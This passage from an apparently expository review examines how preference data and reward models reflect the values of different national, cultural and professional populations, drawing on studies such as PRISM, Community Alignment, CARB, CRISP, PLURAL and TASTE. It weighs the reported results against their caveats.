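The ranking of the chatbots varied by region. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. However, only 60 participants came from Asia and 118 from Africa. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people could barely distinguish the ten leading models, so shifts of this size may be due to chance. People with different backgrounds also raised different topics, and a chatbot can rank higher in a region because it is good at the topics people there ask about.

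Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed far more people before building Community Alignment. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or writing help, and picked a favorite from four answers in a local language. One was a Llama model's default answer. In most cases, the other three differed along one of two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional to secular values, and the second from "survival" values (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" values (individual autonomy).

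People's preferences varied widely within each of the five countries but little between them. The researchers suspect that everyday requests don't bring out the national differences that appear in surveys about God or abortion. If so, an American dataset might predict the average Brazilian's choice of travel tips quite well but be wrong about many individual Brazilians.

But the comparison between countries leaves out all cases where someone picked the default answer, and countries did differ in how often people picked it. Americans chose it 61 percent of the time, Italians 53, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35. The default answer usually leaned towards secular or self-expression values, so the difference could reflect people's values, a preference for the model's usual style, or both. The countries may therefore be less similar than the main result suggests.

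Some developers take national values from existing surveys instead of recruiting raters. *PLURAL* (2026) bases its dataset on the answers of 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. These samples are much more representative than the usual pool of annotators, but findings by Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest the differences between countries in such surveys may not carry over to everyday requests.

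### How similar answers hide differences

Annotators can reveal a preference only if the answers differ on it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both answers in a pair are secular, annotators who are religious and those who aren't may well choose the same one, perhaps because it is warmer or shorter.

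Pairs like this are common because chatbots tend to give similar answers. When the researchers drew four answers to the same request from one model, only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional answer and 30 percent included a survival-oriented one, averaged across models. When they asked a model to write four answers with diverse values at once, these figures rose to 60 and 53 percent.

The researchers then tested whether a model could learn values from each kind of dataset. They had an AI judge label the more traditional answer to PRISM's prompts as preferred. They used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the resulting pairs and had the same judge compare the trained model's answers with the original model's.

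| Answers in the training data | Win rate for traditional values |
|---|---|
| Separate samples from one model | 48.9% |
| PRISM's original answers from 21 models | 56.3% |
| Diverse answers that one model wrote together | 81.2% |

All three cases used the same labeling rule, so the difference came from the answers. Using answers from 21 different chatbots helped much less than asking one chatbot for varied answers.

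If the target's test pairs rarely offer a choice between values, a preference model trained on outside data can get those values wrong with almost no loss of accuracy. Its accuracy will then understate how much the target's preferences differ from those in the outside data. A developer who only wants to rank an assistant's usual drafts may not mind, since those drafts lack variety too. But the test can't show what users would choose from a wider range of answers.

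Community Alignment itself uses the more varied answers. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, about two thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people labeled each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it possible to measure how much people disagree about the same answers. The annotators are less representative than YouGov's samples. All had to know some English, 69 percent of those in India were men, and people over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers also provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

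### Many outsiders against a few insiders

A large number of outside raters can predict a group's majority choice better than a few of its own members can. Suppose 60 percent of Korean home cooks and 55 percent of American home cooks prefer answer A. A majority vote among five randomly chosen Koreans picks A only 68 percent of the time, because small samples often miss a modest majority. A vote among 101 Americans picks A about 84 percent of the time, roughly as often as a vote among 25 Koreans. A vote among 1,001 Americans almost always picks A.

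This works only if both groups lean the same way. If 45 percent of Americans prefer A, a majority vote among 101 of them picks A 16 percent of the time, and a larger vote picks A even less often.

Most preference pairs have a single label, but training a judge on many people's choices has an effect similar to taking a vote. Anthropic's largest judge was trained only on crowdworkers' choices, yet it agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

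In direct tests, combining labels by majority vote raised agreement moderately. When Stiennon and colleagues replaced one labeler's choice with the majority choice of three, agreement with the researchers rose from 72 to 77 percent. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares AI models with people who classify texts. Replacing individual people's labels with their majority vote raised agreement with the models by an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Taking a majority vote among the models instead raised their agreement with individual people by 0.07.

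Averaging the test labels can also make a judge look better than people when it isn't. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, an AI judge matched the majority's choice of the more persuasive argument 72 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56 percent of the time. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, warns against concluding from such figures that the AI is better, because anyone will agree more easily with an average than with one other person. A fairer method leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the AI or that annotator agrees more with the rest. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the AI did at least as well as the person in 84 percent of these comparisons, so part of its advantage appears to be real.

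The best evidence on how much accuracy a judge loses when it is trained on other people's labels comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments. The researchers split their labelers into five groups, trained judges on four and tested them on the fifth. The judges were right 72.4 percent of the time for labelers from the training groups and 69.6 percent for the fifth group. A larger or cleaner dataset could make up that 2.8-point loss. But all five groups worked for the same company under the same instructions, so the loss could be much larger between chefs and home cooks, or between people in different countries.

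Kirk and colleagues tested both the benefit of larger samples and the risk of leaving people out. They let random groups of PRISM participants pick the chatbot with the highest average rating, then looked at how the wider American or British sample had rated it. Groups of 10 tended to make worse choices for their own population than groups of 100. In the American sample, groups of 100 white participants seemed to choose better for the whole population than representative groups of 100, but their choices were worse for non-white participants. The researchers caution that the samples are small and that the groups had discussed different topics. If the difference is real, though, asking more white participants would not remove it.

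## Tests of whether the judge shares the target population's values

In most preference pairs, one answer is clearer or more correct, so a judge can predict a population's choices well without having learned much about its values. Several research groups have tried to remove this shortcut by testing judges on pairs of answers that are similar in quality but suit different cultures or priorities.

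### Matching an answer to a culture

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 questions in ten languages. It treats each language as one culture, which is crude, since people from Morocco to Iraq speak Arabic. The questions cover everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and language, such as the meaning of idioms. A judge scores four answers to each question and is right if the correct one gets the highest score, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

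Strong language models wrote the correct answer to each question using a reference text from a source such as the World Values Survey or the Cultural Atlas, a guide to national customs. No population chose the correct answers. Models from a pool of 24 wrote the wrong answers using texts that deliberately didn't match the culture. Three annotators checked 200 sets of answers per culture, with more than 80 percent agreement. A judge may still be able to identify the correct answers by their quality to some extent, because only strong models wrote them, while weaker models wrote some of the wrong ones.

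Qwen3-235B, a general language model that the researchers asked to pick an answer, had the highest average score, at 76.5 percent. Models of this kind took seven of the top ten places. The best judge that scores answers, a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, got 73.0 percent. All the judges did well on safety. Values were the hardest area, and results there varied most between cultures.

A good score in English was a poor predictor of scores in other languages. Among the top ten judges, INF-ORM, which is built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, had the highest English score (77.5 percent) and the lowest Vietnamese score (64.3 percent).

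In a smaller comparison on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, scores went as low as 37.1 percent. The lowest scores came from judges that write out their reasoning and had trained mostly on mathematics and code. The five judges were almost tied on M-RewardBench, the translated benchmark of general quality, but not on CARB.

| Judge | M-RewardBench (guessing gets 50) | CARB (guessing gets 25) |
|---|---|---|
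| RRM-7B | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 79.9 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.4 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 72.3 |
| The researchers' own judge, 7 billion parameters | 80.4 | 78.8 |

A developer choosing by M-RewardBench would have no reason to prefer any of the five. The choice matters, though, if the aim is a model that answers well across cultures. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with 17 different judges, the judges' CARB scores explained more than 60 percent of the variation in the results on three cultural tests. M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10 percent. (GPT-4o graded two of the three tests.)

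The researchers' own judge was trained on preference data that included culture-specific pairs, and most of its lead seems to come from those data. When they retrained an older reasoning judge on the same data, its score rose from 54.6 to 75.5 percent on CARB but by only 1.4 points on M-RewardBench. If they produced the culture-specific pairs in the same way as the test, some of the gain on CARB may come from the judge learning to recognize wrong answers made that way.

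Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested whether judges rely on surface cues. They made two kinds of edits to 100 answers each for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. For example, if an answer says that people at a Korean table wait for the eldest to start eating, a substantive edit might change "eldest" to "youngest" but keep the word "Korean". A surface edit would keep the custom but delete the word "Korean", rephrase the sentence or translate it. A judge that scores the custom rather than the wording should change its score a lot after a substantive edit and very little after a surface edit. Of ten judges, only the three with the highest CARB scores in their categories did so. The other seven reacted more to the surface edits.

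### Small judges trained on cultural norms

General judges may do poorly on such tests because their training pairs seldom depended on culture. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained judges on culture-dependent pairs. They collected 1,636 written norms, which describe how people in a given culture are expected to behave, and had language models turn them into 4,192 short stories covering 19 cultures. In each story a character has to decide what to do, and the text never states the norm.

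Various language models answered each scenario, and GPT-5.6 Sol was given the norm and graded the answers from 1 to 5. Any two answers with different grades became a preference pair. In a check on a set of answers, human annotators agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol about as well as with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 and 0.70, respectively).

The resulting judges have only 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues had these and seven general judges each pick the best of 16 answers on two benchmarks. NormCompass consists of 222 of the researchers' own scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol again graded the answers from 1 to 5. CultureForest is a separate benchmark with its own grading.

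| Judge that picked the answer | Parameters | NormCompass | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random pick) | – | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| CRISP | 0.6 billion | 3.87 | 58.9 |
| Skywork V2 on Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 3.60 | 54.5 |
| CRISP | 4 billion | 3.92 | 60.2 |
| Skywork V2 on Qwen3 | 4 billion | 3.71 | 55.4 |
| QRM | 27 billion | 3.80 | 56.2 |
| INF-ORM | 70 billion | 3.83 | 55.4 |

The NormCompass result is weak evidence because GPT-5.6 Sol both labeled the training pairs and graded the test, so the CRISP judges may have just learned GPT-5.6 Sol's preferences. CultureForest is a better test, and there the CRISP judges beat Skywork judges of the same size, also built on Qwen3, by more than 4 points. All seven general judges did worse on CultureForest than a random pick, and worse with 16 answers to choose from than with 8. The gaps are small, but they suggest that these judges reward something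 that works slightly against cultural fit.

The gap was much larger in reinforcement learning. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 56.2 on CultureForest before training. Training with the larger CRISP judge raised this to 57.6, while training with the Skywork judge of the same size lowered it to 24.0. The Skywork-trained model's score on a test of cultural knowledge rose from 73.1 to 76.7, so lost knowledge of the norms does not explain the drop. A drop this large may have a cause unrelated to culture, such as a change in the length or format of the answers.

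### More local data or more relevant data

CRISP's pairs differ from general preference data in both origin and subject. *PLURAL* comes closer to separating these differences, because it compares two local datasets. It turned the survey answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries into preference pairs. For each person, a language model wrote dilemmas, each with two pieces of advice, one in line with the person's survey answers and one against them. In one pair, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred answer advises against it.

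The other dataset was Community Alignment, in which people chose between chatbot answers. The researchers kept only the conversations that participants had started themselves, after instructions to raise something important to them or representative of their values. They then used DPO to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on each dataset, separately for India and Brazil. (They did not train separate judges.)

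The researchers tested the models on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. GLOBE describes each society on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and respect for hierarchy. GPT-5 Mini placed each answer on a seven-point scale, and the researchers measured how far the tested model's averages were from the country's.

For India, training on PLURAL's 18,096 rows reduced the error by 27.7 percent, and training on Community Alignment's 53,988 rows reduced it by less. For Brazil, PLURAL's 18,157 rows again reduced the error, while Community Alignment's 32,648 did not. People from both countries also compared the two models' answers and chose the one more typical of their country's values. The probability that they chose the PLURAL-trained model was 62 percent in India and 52 percent in Brazil, which is no different from a coin toss in Brazil's case.

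The difference in data volume is probably smaller than the difference in row counts. The researchers got many of the Community Alignment rows by splitting one choice among several answers into pairs. If every choice among four answers became three pairs, the Indian rows represent only about 18,000 choices. PLURAL's rows are also far from independent, since they represent 100 people per country. Language may matter too, because PLURAL is entirely in English and most of Community Alignment is in other languages. This would put Community Alignment at a disadvantage if the test dilemmas were in English.

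A control experiment gives better evidence that the content matters. The researchers repeated their procedure for India with invented characters in place of survey respondents. About 5,000 rows based on invented characters reduced the error by 7.0 percent, while the same number based on real respondents reduced it by 18.1 percent. Both sets had the same format and language, so the survey answers probably explain the larger reduction.

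Even the models trained on PLURAL reproduced little of the difference between countries. Across the five countries tested, the models differed from one another only 18 percent as much as the countries do. Training directly on the preferred answers, without the rejected ones, raised this to as much as 30 percent, so part of the lost variation is due to DPO rather than the data.

### Adding a country's own labels to a foreign judge

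A developer with a few thousand local labels can also use them to adjust a judge trained on outside data. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) does this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, using preference pairs from PRISM's participants. It starts with two published judges trained on broad preference data, an older one from OpenAssistant and the larger Tülu 3, and calls them "global".

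The table shows pairwise accuracy, averaged over the seven countries. The middle column covers only the pairs on which the unadjusted OpenAssistant judge disagreed with the country's participants, so its accuracy there is zero by definition.

| Further training | OpenAssistant, all pairs | OpenAssistant, disagreements only | Tülu 3, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 0 | 62.6 |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1 | 27.4 | 62.9 |
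| Only pairs where the global judge disagrees | 46.9 | 63.0 | 39.1 |
| The same pairs, with less weight on large disagreements | 62.7 | 40.6 | 61.4 |

Local data improved the older judge by 3.6 points but the newer one by only 0.3. In South Africa, Australia and Israel, Tülu 3 predicted local choices better without local training than with it. A developer could easily conclude that people in these countries want much the same answers as people elsewhere.

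Local training improved the OpenAssistant judge on some pairs from these countries but made it worse on others, so the small net gain understates how much the judge changed. The judge was wrong on about 41 percent of pairs at first, and local training corrected about 27 percent of those errors, which added roughly 11 points of accuracy. Since overall accuracy rose by less than 4 points, local training must also have introduced new errors on about 8 percent of all pairs.

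Oh and colleagues' method tries to keep the gain without the damage. It drops pairs on which the global judge already agrees with the local label, and gives the others a weight. In the basic version this is

weight = e^(−gap)

where the gap is how much higher the global judge scored the answer that local people rejected. A gap of 0.5 leaves a pair with 61 percent of its weight, and a gap of 3 leaves it with 5 percent. Without the weights, training on disagreements alone taught the judges to reverse their previous opinions, and accuracy fell below chance. In a control experiment with the OpenAssistant judge, a looser filter of this kind gave 63.7 percent, while keeping the same number of pairs at random gave 60.3. With Tülu 3, no version gained more than half a point.

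The weights treat a large disagreement as a likely mistake or extreme view, but it can also reflect a real difference between a country's values and the majority's. The method can therefore produce an accurate judge that has learned only the milder local preferences. The researchers describe the disagreements as a convenient measure and warn against reading them as authentic cultural values.

They also compared the judges' scores with national survey results. In Chile, Mexico and Canada, their adjusted OpenAssistant judge matched the distribution of people's answers much better than the global judge did, with similarity rising from about 83 to 92 on a scale of 0 to 100. In Australia, similarity fell slightly. The method had already worked well on PRISM in all four countries, so the average improvement probably overstates what it would achieve elsewhere.

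### Values that come with the pretrained model

Local labels also have to compete with values the judge had before it saw any preference pairs. To measure these values, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, gave a judge prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. They then checked where words from psychologists' lists ranked, including a list for agency, meaning individual goals and achievement (such as "success" and "freedom"), and one for communion, meaning relationships with others (such as "love" and "family").

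The researchers tested ten leading judges built on either Llama or Gemma models, using 54 variations of the prompt. Llama judges ranked agency words higher than Gemma judges did, and Gemma judges ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, as expected if the rankings reflect what the judges favor. The difference is one of degree, since both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. On average, a Llama judge had about four communion words and two agency words, and a Gemma judge had five and none.

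Differences in preference data can't explain this. In earlier work, Christian and several of the same colleagues compared two judges that one developer had trained on the same preference pairs. The judge built on Llama gave its top scores to forms of "Freedom", and the one built on Gemma gave its top scores to forms of "Love". In the new paper, Christian and colleagues trace the difference to the pretrained models. Before any preference training, Llama gave agency words a relatively higher probability as answers to these prompts, and Gemma did the same for communion words.

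To find out how much preference data would remove the difference, the researchers trained judges from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with identical settings. They used either 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second collection. With the Skywork data, the gap between the two judges narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Across the experiments, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to shrink the gap substantially, and the choice of collection mattered little.

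Even that may not be enough for other models. Judges built on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and training on 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between them and the others. A published pair of Llama and Gemma judges differed strikingly even after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had added a term to the loss to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and Christian and colleagues suspect that the term may also have preserved the base model's values.

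The pretraining that lets a judge score Korean answers after training on English pairs also taught it what people tend to call great or terrible. Preference training changes these associations only where the pairs provide a training signal to do so. If clarity or correctness decides nearly all the pairs, the judge learns to reward those qualities and keeps the base model's ranking of freedom and love. Le and colleagues used anchoring to protect the pretrained representation and help judges transfer between datasets, but this may have the drawback of preserving such rankings too.

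Most native datasets are far smaller than 100,000 pairs. The cooking company's 5,000 labels might teach a judge which recipes its users like. But on a question the labels don't cover, such as whether to cook for oneself or for the family, the judge's answer could depend more on whether its base model is Llama or Gemma than on whether the annotators were Korean or American. Comparing a native and a foreign judge built on different base models therefore can't show whose values the data conveyed.

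Judges rarely score one-word answers, and a preference for the word "freedom" may not affect how a judge ranks two paragraphs of advice. The earlier paper found similar patterns in longer replies, but Christian and colleagues did not measure how much the difference changes a judge's choices between ordinary answers.

### A professional population

The target population can also be a profession. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them rated each proposal, discussed it in pairs and then revised their ratings.

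The test has 92 pairs. In each, one researcher was strongly confident in both ratings after the discussion, and those ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. That researcher's preference counts as the correct answer. To estimate how well a human expert would do, Baig and colleagues compared this preference with ratings from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The two matched 77 percent of the time.

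The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, and the weakest on about 41 percent. Guessing would usually produce a score between 40 and 60 percent, so even the best result is only just distinguishable from chance. The other models all scored within that range. They were released between about October 2025 and the summer of 2026, when general ability improved quickly, but apart from Fable 5's result there is no clear sign that agreement with these researchers also improved.

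One cause is that the models and the researchers reward different things. Both were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often favored the proposal that answered the question more directly. On 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question from the models raised their accuracy by 17 points.

None of the models had been trained on the researchers' choices. Showing them examples of those choices helped some models but not others. The models' written explanations suggest that they often picked up crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher likes. TASTE therefore shows that general models don't share this group's preferences, but not how well a judge trained on many more of the group's labels would do.

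Experts would also struggle with unselected pairs. For proposals answering the same question, researchers' initial preferences matched their colleagues' only 53 percent of the time, and discussion alone did not improve this. Agreement rose to 68 percent only for ratings that researchers gave with strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues analyzed the recorded discussions and attributed 17 percent of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal, 23 percent to different expectations about what an experiment would find, and 21 percent to different views of how much qualities such as importance and novelty should count. Only the last is clearly a difference in values.

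*IdeaTaste* (2026) has a much larger sample but measures what models write, not how they judge. It compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the work of human research communities in four areas of computer science. The agents found many of the same broad directions as the researchers but were worse at turning them into the concrete approaches the communities pursued.

### Can such tests be trusted?

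Many criticisms of ordinary preference data also apply to these tests. TASTE depends on ten people. Oh and colleagues held out about 15 percent of participants for testing, so a country with just over 20 participants would have only three or four in its test set. Language models wrote the answers in CARB, CRISP, PLURAL and TASTE, and AI models did much of the grading.

The samples in the PRISM experiment are small enough that a half-point gain should be ignored. CARB has hundreds of questions per language, so small samples can't explain why judges that are equally good on a general benchmark score anywhere from 41 to 79 percent on it. Part of that range could come from a systematic flaw in how the researchers made the wrong answers, which a larger sample would not remove.

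The national differences that surveys record may also not carry over to everyday requests, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues' results suggest. A judge with the wrong national values might therefore do little harm when it ranks travel tips, but much more when someone asks whether to leave a job to care for a parent. For PLURAL's human evaluation, the researchers used only the harder kind of question, choosing the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most. They asked evaluators which answer was more typical of their country and which better matched their own values, but analyzed only the replies about the country.

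AI graders are harder to trust because they are language models with inherited values of their own. GPT-5 Mini's scores might bring a model closer to GPT-5 Mini's idea of Indian values rather than to the values people in India hold. This is less likely for India because people there also preferred the PLURAL-trained model in the human evaluation, but that evaluation gives no such support for Brazil. CRISP's human check covered only the grades, not whether people from the 19 cultures preferred the answers its judges selected.

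The finding about base models avoids most of these problems because it doesn't require knowing what any population values. Christian and colleagues trained two judges on the same people's choices, and the judges ranked agency and communion differently. At most one judge can have reproduced those people's priorities, and accuracy on ordinary preference pairs may not reveal which, if either, did.
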